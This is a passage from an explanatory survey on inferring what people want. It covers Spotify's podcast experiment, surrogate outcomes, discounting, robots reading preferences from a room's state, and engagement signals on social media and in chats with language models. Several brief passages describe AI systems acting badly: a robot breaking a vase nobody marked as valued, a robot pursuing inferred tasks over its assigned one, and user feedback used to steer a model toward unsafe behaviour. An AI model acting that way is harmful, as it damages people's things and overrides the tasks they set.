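Here, the mutual information I is the average amount by which adding the incomplete histories to the complete ones reduces uncertainty about a show's reward. It describes the shows and their listeners, not the program, because it counts everything that could be learned if every user received the show. With normal distributions, it equals half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance without the incomplete histories to the variance with them. In the example, with very many listeners and no complete histories yet, it is ½ · ln(1/0.36), or 0.51.

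The paper proves an upper limit on the expected daily loss of a program that explores by Thompson sampling. Apart from a small rounding term, this limit is exp(−VoPF) times the upper limit for a program that learns only from complete histories. When VoPF is 0.51, this factor is 0.6. Because the factor compares upper limits, the actual reduction in loss could be larger or smaller, but in the paper's simulations it followed the predicted pattern closely.

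The researchers also ran simulations with the real listening histories of 200 shows. One program used only whether people came back the day after they discovered a show. For the first 60 days it did about as badly as a program that waited for complete histories, and it barely improved afterwards, when the waiting program had begun to learn. The program with progressive feedback did only slightly worse than one that unrealistically received all 60 days of data at once.

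However, it lost this advantage when the researchers replaced the beliefs learned from older shows with an uninformative starting point, and then did about as well as the program that waited. The early days of a new show are informative only because 60-day results already exist for older ones. Similarly, the meal assistant could forecast a cholesterol result from a month of weighing only if it had records of other people's weight and cholesterol, and if she responded to food much as they did.

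### The test at Spotify

Spotify tried the filter in an experiment that ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. It ranked the podcasts on one shelf of the app's home page by

score = P(discovery | the user sees the show) × expected active days in the 60 days after a discovery

where a discovery means that the user starts listening to a show for the first time. Both groups of users got this formula. For the control group, the second factor came only from discoveries at least 60 days old, and new shows got a standard value. For the treatment group, it came from the filter.

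| Change in the treatment group, per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | up nearly 30% | slightly down |
| 60-day active days | up over 50% | up 7% |
| 60-day minutes | up over 50% | up over 10% |

The number of recommendations users saw hardly changed, so the gain came from the choice of shows. In hindsight, the filter had moved recommendations away from the half of new shows with the worst listener retention.

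This is strong evidence for the forecasts, but it doesn't test Thompson sampling, because the version in the experiment ranked shows by their expected score and didn't deliberately explore. Spotify also chose listening over 60 days as the reward in advance. The filter can forecast that listening earlier, but the forecast isn't evidence that 60-day listening measures what listeners value.

### Surrogates that replace the outcome

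The filter uses early data while it waits, and later corrects its forecast with the outcome itself. Researchers often can't wait at all, and so they use a *surrogate*, such as cholesterol in place of heart disease. The best-known method for combining several surrogates is the *surrogate index* of Susan Athey and colleagues. It needs two sets of data. In older records, where people's outcomes are known, the researcher estimates the average outcome for each combination of surrogate values:

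index(s) = E[outcome | surrogates = s]

In a new experiment, where only the surrogates are known so far, she then estimates the effect of an action as

effect = average index with the action − average index without it

Athey's group applied this to a job-training programme in California and found that they could have estimated its effect on employment over nine years using data from the first year and a half.

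For this to work, the action has to affect the outcome *only through the surrogates*. Among people with the same surrogate values, those who received the action must do just as well in the end as those who didn't. The link between surrogates and outcome also has to be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

Suppose that in past records every kilogram lost in the first month went with a cholesterol reading 2 points lower after six months. The assistant tries a new menu with less bread and much more butter, and the woman loses 3 kilograms. The index predicts that her cholesterol will fall by 6 points. But the butter also directly raises her cholesterol by 10 points, so it rises by 4 overall, even though her weight has improved. A perfect correlation between weight and cholesterol in the old records wouldn't have prevented this, because nobody in those records lost weight on a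 high-butter diet.

In medicine, relying on an early indicator instead of the late outcome has killed people. Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

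The Spotify experiment contains a milder case. Across all shows, the new ranking led to slightly fewer discoveries but more listening over 60 days. If Spotify had judged the ranking by discoveries, the early indicator, it would have kept the old one and missed the extra listening.

Zhang and colleagues report that a 2024 system by Yang and others used a surrogate index to choose actions for retaining customers, and treated the early outcomes as perfect surrogates. Zhang and colleagues' own filter is safer because it allows for an imperfect correlation between early and later outcomes and eventually uses the full 60 days of data. Until then, though, its forecasts depend on a new show resembling the old ones. If all the old shows released an episode a week and a new one releases eight at once, listeners may finish it within days and never return. After a strong first week, the filter would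 forecast two good months, with far too little uncertainty.

### Impatience or a lower value

An agent can learn from forecasts what will happen and when. To decide whether a better cholesterol result in six months is worth duller dinners now, it also needs to know the user's discount factor, or how much weight she gives later rewards relative to sooner ones. It might try to learn this from her choices between the two.

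Suppose a shop offers a customer a €10 voucher today or a €12 voucher next month, and she takes the €10. If each voucher is worth its face value to her, her discount factor must be below 10/12, or about 0.83 per month. But she may be perfectly patient and value next month's voucher at less than €10, perhaps because she will be travelling and can't use most of it.

Repeated choices don't settle this. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and takes today's voucher 73 percent of the time, the later voucher must be worth 1 less to her today, so

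γ · v = 9

where v is what the voucher will be worth to her when she gets it. A discount factor of 0.75 with a value of 12 fits, and so does 0.9 with 10, or 1 with 9. The difference matters if the shop offers her both vouchers today. She should take the second one if it is worth 12 to her, but not if it is worth 9.

Longer problems have the same gap. Even with an anchor in every state, a person's choice probabilities provide only as many numbers as there are unknown rewards, which leaves none to determine the discount factor. Kang's equation for the value of each state has a solution for any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, and each solution leads to rewards that reproduce her choices exactly. With a discount factor of 0, everything she does for the sake of the future appears as something she enjoys in itself. Rawat and Rust trace the general result to work by Hotz and Miller,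 Rust, and Magnac and Thesmar, among others. Economists often respond by assuming a discount factor.

Her beliefs can also be part of the same product. If she thinks there is only a 75 percent chance that the shop will honour next month's voucher, a value of 12 and complete patience also give 9. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. When the reward is known, researchers can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, on the reasonable assumption that a server wants to win the game.

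### Varying the delay

The simplest way to separate impatience from value is to offer the same reward at different delays. If the shop offers the later voucher after two months instead of one, its value today is γ²·v, and the three explanations give different predictions.

| Discount factor per month | Value on receipt | Value today, 1 month's delay | Value today, 2 months' delay | Probability that she takes the €10 over the 2-month voucher |
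|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.73 |

This works only if the voucher is worth the same to her in both months. If she will be travelling in the first month and at home in the second, the calculation will make her look more patient than she is. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that suitable restrictions on the rewards can identify the discount factor, provided that people's beliefs are accurate. Assuming that the voucher has equal value in both months is one such restriction, and the researcher has to justify it on grounds other than the choices. Data from several experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons can also help, as discussed earlier.

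The table also assumes *exponential* discounting, in which each month's delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that *hyperbolic* discounting often describes people better. It gives a reward at time t the weight

1 / (1 + k·t)

so the first month of waiting matters more than the tenth. Suppose she values the voucher at 10 and discounts exponentially by 0.9 a month. Someone who values it at 10.125 and discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.125 would make exactly the same choices at delays of one and two months. At three months, the voucher would be worth 7.29 to the first person and 7.36 to the second. It would take a great many choices to detect that difference.

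### Preferences that reverse as time passes

With hyperbolic discounting, a person can change her mind although nothing has happened except that time has passed. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and the benefits one step later have 30. Going home has 0. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth

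−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than staying at home. Once she is at the gym, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. She would now rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

What she does depends on how she deals with the reversal. A *resolute* person sticks to her first plan, buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* person buys it because she expects to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home, so she never buys it. An observer who assumed exponential discounting could easily mistake the sophisticated person for someone who doesn't care about fitness, and the naive person for someone who values the membership itself.

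Skalse and Abate ask what an observer could learn with unlimited data if she knew both the discount function and how the person deals with reversals. They add Boltzmann noise to each type of planner and study environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated people, the ambiguity in the rewards amounts to one free number for each state, as with potential shaping, but computing the altered rewards requires working backwards from the end of the episode.

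Using the inferred reward with a different discount function causes problems. The rewards in the following table are invented to fit the gym example.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| *Hyperbolic, from the start:* buy and exercise | 1 | 1 |
| *Hyperbolic, from the start:* buy, then go home | −1 | −1 |
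| *Hyperbolic, at the gym:* advantage of going home over exercising | 1 | 1 |
| *Exponential (γ = 0.9), from the start:* buy and exercise | 8.9 | −7.1 |

Staying at home from the start is worth 0 throughout. Under reward A, she finds exercise unpleasant but likes the benefits. Under reward B, she loves buying memberships and hates being at the gym, whatever she does there. Whether she is naive or sophisticated, she would behave the same way under A as under B. Suppose the assistant treats her reversals as a weakness and so plans for her as if she discounted exponentially. It should buy the membership under reward A but not under reward B, and her behaviour can't show which reward is correct.

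Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment of the type they study. For any true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the person's own discount function but different behaviour under the new one. The two discount functions need only differ in how much they discount a reward one step away, so the result also covers a change from one exponential discount factor to another.

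The theorem doesn't show that the wrong reward is plausible. Most people would reject reward B at once because it makes going home from the gym so much worse than staying at home. But that judgement relies on what they already know about people, which serves the same purpose as the economist's anchor.

### Whether to correct for impatience

Even if the assistant learned that reward A and hyperbolic discounting describe her exactly, it still wouldn't know whether to get her to exercise. Skalse and Abate note that once preferences change over time, one policy can be better than another in more than one sense. The assistant could follow her view before she buys the membership, her view at the gym, or a more patient view than she has ever held.

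Whether her discounting is a mistake is a question about values that no choice data can answer. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the discounting could be an error in her planner, which the assistant should compensate for, or part of what she wants, which it should respect. The methods of Evans and others assume an answer by treating hyperbolic discounting as a bias. Consistent discounting isn't necessarily correct either. Someone with a daily discount factor of 0.95 never reverses her plans, but she gives almost no weight to her health in six months, and a doctor might well call that a mistake.

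People's willingness to pay to restrict themselves does not settle whether they regard their later reluctance as an error. If the woman would lose a deposit worth 2 by going home from the gym, she would exercise, because −1 is better than −2. Before buying the membership, a sophisticated woman would pay up to 1 for this arrangement, since it turns an evening at home worth 0 into a plan worth 1. But once she is at the gym, she would also pay up to 1 to get out of it, because going home freely is worth 0 and exercising is worth −1. An assistant that books her a class with a cancellation fee therefore favors her earlier preference over her later one.

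## Inferring preferences from the state people leave behind

A robot that has just arrived in someone's home has no comparisons, scores or outcomes to learn from, but it can observe the state of the home. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so the state of a room is evidence of what they want. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. The shortest route goes over a vase, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it.

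Inverse reward design can't infer this preference if the designer's test environment had no vase. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* finds that the state of a room is particularly good evidence about what a robot should leave alone, which people tend to forget to include when they write a reward.

### One state and all its possible pasts

If the robot had watched Alice, it could use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It has seen only the last state, s₀. It therefore considers every sequence of T steps that could have ended in s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

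p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all pasts τ that end in s₀

Here θ stands for the weights of Alice's reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. The probability of one past is

p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

where p(s₋T) is the probability that she started where this past starts, P comes from the transition rules, and π is a Boltzmann-type policy that takes later rewards into account.

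Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, by one of two equally long routes, and one of them leads over the vase. If she doesn't mind breaking it, the chance of an intact vase is 0.5. If a broken vase costs her 3 and β = 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. Starting from an even prior, the posterior probability that she minds is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) = 0.655

One crossing is weak evidence. After ten independent crossings, the chance that the vase is still intact is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 if she cares about it and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 if she doesn't. An intact vase then raises the posterior probability that she cares above 0.998.

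Now suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that she crossed the room. The vase survives if she stayed away or if she crossed and went round it. The probability of this is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995 if she minds breaking it and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 if she doesn't, so the posterior probability that she minds is only 0.51. If she certainly never went near the vase, it survives with probability 1 either way, so the robot learns nothing about her preference, just as it learned nothing about lava from a map without any.

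Jeon and colleagues propose a simpler formula, which treats s₀ as Alice's choice among all possible end states and scores each state by the average reward of the pasts that lead to it. The two formulas give the same posterior for the single crossing above, but not if ten equally good routes go round the vase and one leads over it. Someone who doesn't care about the vase would leave it intact 10 times in 11, so the sum over pasts gives a posterior of 0.52. The simpler formula still gives 0.655, because it doesn't depend on how many pasts lead to each state. The sum over pasts seems better here because it accounts for the chance that the vase survived by luck.

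### Climbing the gradient

The method by Shah's group, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), starts with some weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes s₀ more probable:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

For each possible past, the program works out how it would adjust the weights if that past were a demonstration. It then averages the adjustments, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given s₀ and the current θ. When every action has one certain result, the adjustment for a single past is

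∇ ln p(τ | θ) = feature counts in τ − feature counts expected from the same start under θ

In the example with one crossing, suppose the weight on a broken vase is currently 0. The vase is intact, so no breakages occurred in any possible past, but a person with a weight of 0 would cause 0.5 breakages on average. The difference is −0.5, so the program lowers the weight. At a weight of −3 the difference is still −0.05, so without a prior the weight would keep falling indefinitely. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it settles at about −0.4 after one crossing and −1.6 after ten.

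The program can build up the sums one step at a time instead of listing every past. This is feasible on a small grid, as long as the robot knows the transition rules. RLSP returns only the best-fitting weights. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole posterior and averaging the samples, but this was slower and noisier. They suggest a robot could use the full posterior to act cautiously or to decide what to ask Alice.

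### Five small worlds

They tested RLSP in five grid worlds. In each, the robot received s₀ and a written reward, and acted on the sum of that reward and the one it inferred. They compared it with three other robots. One followed the written reward alone, and another was also penalized for any change in the features of s₀. The third used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The table shows which robots behaved as Alice wanted when they knew where she had started.

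| Environment | Written reward alone | Penalty on change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples | no | no | no | yes |
| Batteries, easy version | yes | if the penalty is small | if the penalty is small | yes |
| Batteries, hard version | no | no | no | yes |
| Far-away vase | no | yes | yes | no |

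The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since the train moves regardless of what Alice wants.

In the apple world, the written reward is zero. Alice's basket was empty when she started and now holds two apples. RLSP infers from this that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot keeps picking them. A penalty can only discourage a robot from doing things, so neither of the penalised robots picks any. However, Shah and colleagues aren't sure a robot should take up tasks it has inferred, since it might do them instead of the task Alice gave it.

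In the battery world, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two batteries and has used one. The written reward includes both the running train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes batteries. These preferences are very hard to tell apart because the same action keeps the train running and leaves her with one battery fewer. The confusion is harmless here because either preference leads the robot to put the last battery in the train. But if the room had a bin, a robot that believed she disliked batteries might throw the spare ones away.

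The two likelihoods are almost equal for the far-away vase. It is nowhere near Alice's route but is on the robot's, so RLSP gives it almost no weight and the robot breaks it. The penalties protect this vase because they protect everything, whether or not anybody cares about it.

Oddly, RLSP does better in this last world if it isn't given Alice's starting position. She might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have broken the vase, so the intact vase becomes evidence that she cares about it. Shah and colleagues explain that considering more possible pasts keeps RLSP from overfitting to a few. But the robot is right partly by luck, because Alice had no reason to pass the vase, and it would have survived even if she didn't care about it.

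The results also depend on how much weight the inferred reward gets relative to the written one. The inferred reward mostly favours keeping things as they are, which Shah calls a "status quo bias", whereas Alice probably wrote her reward because she wanted something to change. The group tuned this weight for every method. In a later rerun, researchers raised the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot changed its behaviour. This made sense only because they knew that the written reward led to bad behaviour. The tests are therefore good evidence that a room contains information about what people want, but weaker evidence that a robot could weigh that information correctly against an instruction.

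### From grids to simulated robots

No program can add up all the pasts of a robot with continuously moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, sample likely pasts instead. They train one network to guess which action led to the present state, and another to guess the state before that action. By alternating between the two, the program can run backwards from s₀. It then runs forwards from the resulting starting points with the current policy, and adjusts the weights by

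average feature counts of the backward runs − average feature counts of the forward runs

If the program's current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, its forward runs break the vase, but its backward runs have to end with the vase intact. The program uses this difference to lower its estimate of the reward for breaking the vase.

The method also needs a source of features. If a neural network could learn any reward at all from s₀, it might assign 1 to that state and 0 to every other, which would explain the observation perfectly but be useless. Lindner and colleagues therefore kept the reward as a weighted sum of features and learned the features separately, by training a network to compress and reconstruct states reached through random movements.

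For most of the tests, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and gave the program only 1, 10 or 50 states from that policy's runs. They compared the program with a method that ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed states.

| Task | Expert's return | Simulating the past, 1 state | 10 states | 50 states | Resemblance only, 1 state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
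| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 339 | 6 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,078 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 7,588 | 12,443 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falls | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 1,667 | 2,537 |

Only the pendulum figures offer any evidence that a robot needs to simulate the past. On the other three tasks, the resemblance method did better from one state, probably because each state includes the speed of every joint, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of what the robot needs to learn. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the pendulum's standard error is almost as large as its average, so one run must have nearly succeeded while the others failed. The hopper also tended to fall over, and when a fall ended the episode, its return from one state was 68 out of a possible total of about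 3,274.

The better evidence comes from two skills for which nobody had a reward formula. From a single state, the program learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg and move slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell. The resemblance method produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder and took 50 states to match closely. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos, because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive. When they optimised the learned rewards for longer, the behaviour got worse, and the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The rewards were good enough to train a policy that stayed near the simulated pasts, but not one that was optimised further.

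In a blog post of the same name, Lindner and Shah (2021) contrast the single state with the 750 human comparisons needed to teach the cheetah to run. But in their experiments the "human" was another cheetah with the same body, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour. A household robot would have to work out what Alice's habits imply for its own tasks, which differ from hers.

Little work has directly followed up on Lindner's paper. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) cites it alongside psychological research on how people interpret physical evidence. Wichers (2020) had already tried a different approach in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, looking for preferences inside a trained agent. The agent collected apples and lost some whenever it made a simulated human angry. Using 50 labelled examples, a classifier based on the agent's network scored 0.93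 at predicting whether the human was content, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier based only on an image of the environment scored 0.80. The method still needs somebody to label the examples.

Recent work on tidying robots uses the state of a room without simulating how it came about. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot decides where to put new objects based on the current arrangement and earlier observations of the user arranging things. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four reasons for an object's place: it fits there, it is within easy reach, it belongs with the things around it, or people would expect to find it there. A planner guided by participants' preferences on these produced arrangements close to their own. All four reasons apply to a mug beside the kettle, so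 the robot would need to see more of the kitchen to tell which one matters to the user.

### What the robot has to know

The inference depends on knowing how the world changes by itself. Lindner and Shah give the example of a visitor who sees a house of cards and, without being told, takes care not to knock it over. Because cards don't stack themselves, somebody must have put effort into building it. A robot whose model of the world left this out would have no reason to be careful, and one whose model left out that milk goes sour might conclude that the owner of an old carton likes sour milk. Lindner's group found it hard to train good models for inferring earlier states from later ones. Errors built up at each step, so going back 30 steps gave worse results than going back 10.

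The robot also needs a rough idea of how long people have been acting. Shah and colleagues tested RLSP with different assumptions about how many steps Alice had taken. If it assumed too few, it remained unsure what she wanted, since one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumed too many, it was still right about what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that she avoids breaking it. But it underestimated how much she wanted apples, since someone who picks only two in 100 steps can't want them very much.

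RLSP also assumes that Alice's plans end when the robot arrives. If it arrives the evening before she goes on holiday, it may infer that she likes having a packed suitcase in the hall.

Finally, people must have been *able to change what they left alone*. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his messy room. A robot that assumes he had time would conclude that he doesn't mind the mess. Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. In a shared home, each person's choices also limit the others'. If one flatmate keeps the heating low and the other has given up arguing, a robot that models them as one person will infer that both like the cold.

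## Clicks, edits and replies as evidence of what users want

An app can record nearly everything people do in it, including what they open, how long they stay, and what they copy, change, answer or ignore. People give explicit opinions much less often. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users give a language model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to learn from behaviour.

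But the same behaviour can have many causes. Suppose the meal assistant sends the woman an article called "The vegetable doctors refuse to eat", and she opens it. She may be interested in nutrition, she may open every article she is sent, or the title may have made her curious about which vegetable it is. If people open 60 percent of the articles they turn out to value and 40 percent of the others, a click moves even odds that she will value the article to only 3 to 2. If a misleading title leads people to open both kinds equally often, a click is no evidence that she will value it. Silence is ambiguous too, since someone who stops replying may have what she needs or may have given up.

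### Consuming more and gaining less

A person may also choose something freely and wish she hadn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody moves it out of reach.

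Their model splits a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post or video, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It stays interested after each item with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then an item is worth v̄ on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The expected results of a session are

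items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

gain = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she consumed because she couldn't stop. The reflective side foresees all this, so she stays away if the expected gain is negative. With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Gain per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
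| No pull on the impulsive side | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong pull | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Stronger pull | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too strong | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| No pull, but interest lasts longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The second and last rows have the same session length, but she gains more than twice as much in the last. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps increasing the pull, its figures improve steadily until she suddenly quits.

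Content that appeals to impulse can still be good for her. Suppose a stronger pull also makes each item more valuable, so that v̄ = 2 + p. Her gain then peaks at 14.7, when p is 0.68 and a session lasts about 12 items. A company that maximises session length will raise p to 0.95, where sessions average nearly 30 items and she gains nothing.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on real users. The company in it wants only to make people happy, so the harm comes from its wrong model of how they choose. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the ones that count, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Given that assumption, a return visit is better evidence than a long session, because the reflective side decides whether to come back. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something, and the gain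 can be small, as in the third row, where she keeps returning for a gain of 1.

### One trusted signal as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to work out how much each kind of behaviour reveals. They studied notifications that Twitter (now X) sent to millions of users, and treated value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if she doesn't. Behaviour alone can't determine V because it never appears in the data. They therefore chose an *anchor*, a rare action whose meaning they were willing to assume. Users could click "See less often" on a notification, and the model assumes that nobody does so with one they value:

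P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0

The paper starts by assuming that users value half of all notifications. Suppose they click "See less often" on 1 percent of all notifications. Those clicks all fall on the unwanted half, so users click it on 2 percent of unwanted notifications. If they click it on only 0.14 percent of the notifications they replied to, then 0.14/2, or 7 percent, of these were unwanted and users valued the other 93 percent.

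This calculation requires the anchor to depend on value alone, but it also depends on whether the user opened the notification, because people often open one before deciding that they want fewer like it. If 3 percent of opened notifications got a "See less often", the same arithmetic would give the impossible result that 150 percent of them were unwanted. A simple version of the model that ignored all such links between behaviours produced mostly impossible probabilities.

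The full model lets opening a notification change the chance of a "See less often", so it requires an estimate of how often people open notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that users valued none of those and half of the ones an algorithm had picked. If users click on 7 percent of the random notifications and 10 percent of the picked ones, then 0.5 × 7/10, or 35 percent, of the picked notifications they clicked on were unwanted. The model's estimate for clicks therefore depends on the assumption about random notifications, not on the anchor. They also warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

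The anchor can also be used to estimate what the other behaviours show about value, if some further conditions hold. Its probability must depend on whether the user valued the notification, and it must not affect the other behaviours. Once a user has clicked "See less often", whether she opened the notification first must not change what that click shows about its value to her. Under these assumptions, the probability that a user valued a notification was 0.65 if she clicked on it in the app, 0.77 if she watched its video, 0.84 if she followed a link and 0.93 if she replied. Long use of the app afterwards was strong evidence of value if she had opened the notification from her phone's home screen (0.91), but not if she was already in the app (0.64).

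This order looks sensible, but that is weak support for the model, because the researchers had revised it after an earlier version implied that most behaviours were signs of low value. They didn't compare the estimates with what users said in surveys. They considered using the "favourite" button as a positive anchor, but people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

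Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did ask users in a later audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

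Twitter had trained its ranking to predict engagement, and the tweets the ranking selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. These tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations each), and they left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations).

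Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what people wanted to see, but it was misleading for political tweets.

The group then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said about them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People's stated preferences may therefore have drawbacks of their own, although the re-ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in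 general.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at which behaviours might be responsible. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each person. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation between their values and those the feed promoted was −0.15.

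Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with those values, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to object. Yet according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people reply to argue with posts they dislike, a system that learns from replies will show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested experimentally whether objections explain the weak correlation. Only about 7 percent of the 961 engagements they recorded were replies, so the correlations for replies are based on few cases.

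### A user's next message as a training signal

Replies to a language model are easier to interpret because the user is usually addressing the model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use a user's next message to train the model, without asking anyone for ratings. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model adds a short explanation, and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no.

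The program shows the same model the question again, together with the complaint, and calculates how probable each piece of the original answer has become. (Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.) The signal for token i is

Aᵢ = log [ P(tokenᵢ | conversation, next message, earlier tokens) / P(tokenᵢ | conversation, earlier tokens) ]

If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the token's signal is −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to write it in similar situations. Tokens that become more probable get a positive signal. When the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

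The method depends on the model treating the message as advice. If the model read the complaint as evidence of what the answer had been, the unwanted explanation would become more probable, because people complain in this way after getting one. The prompt avoids this by telling the model to use the future message to guide its answer. The model's general knowledge of how people respond replaces an explicit choice model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the total signal for an answer equals the user's reward for it minus a normalising term.

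They trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations selected for signs of feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against a reference model rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its score for following checkable instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. A 4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but it got slightly worse at hard problems, mainly in mathematics and coding. With randomly chosen conversations, the larger model gained less and also did slightly worse on hard problems. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers in the conversations halved its win rate, so the improvement depended on the users' messages.

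About 6,000 other conversations in the collection had no second message, so the method can't learn from them. It learns only from people who replied, and they may differ from those who were satisfied or gave up.

The group also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After the model had 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. Another language model played both the user and the judge, so real people may be harder to learn from. The researchers warn that the method doesn't separate helpful corrections from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

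### Edits

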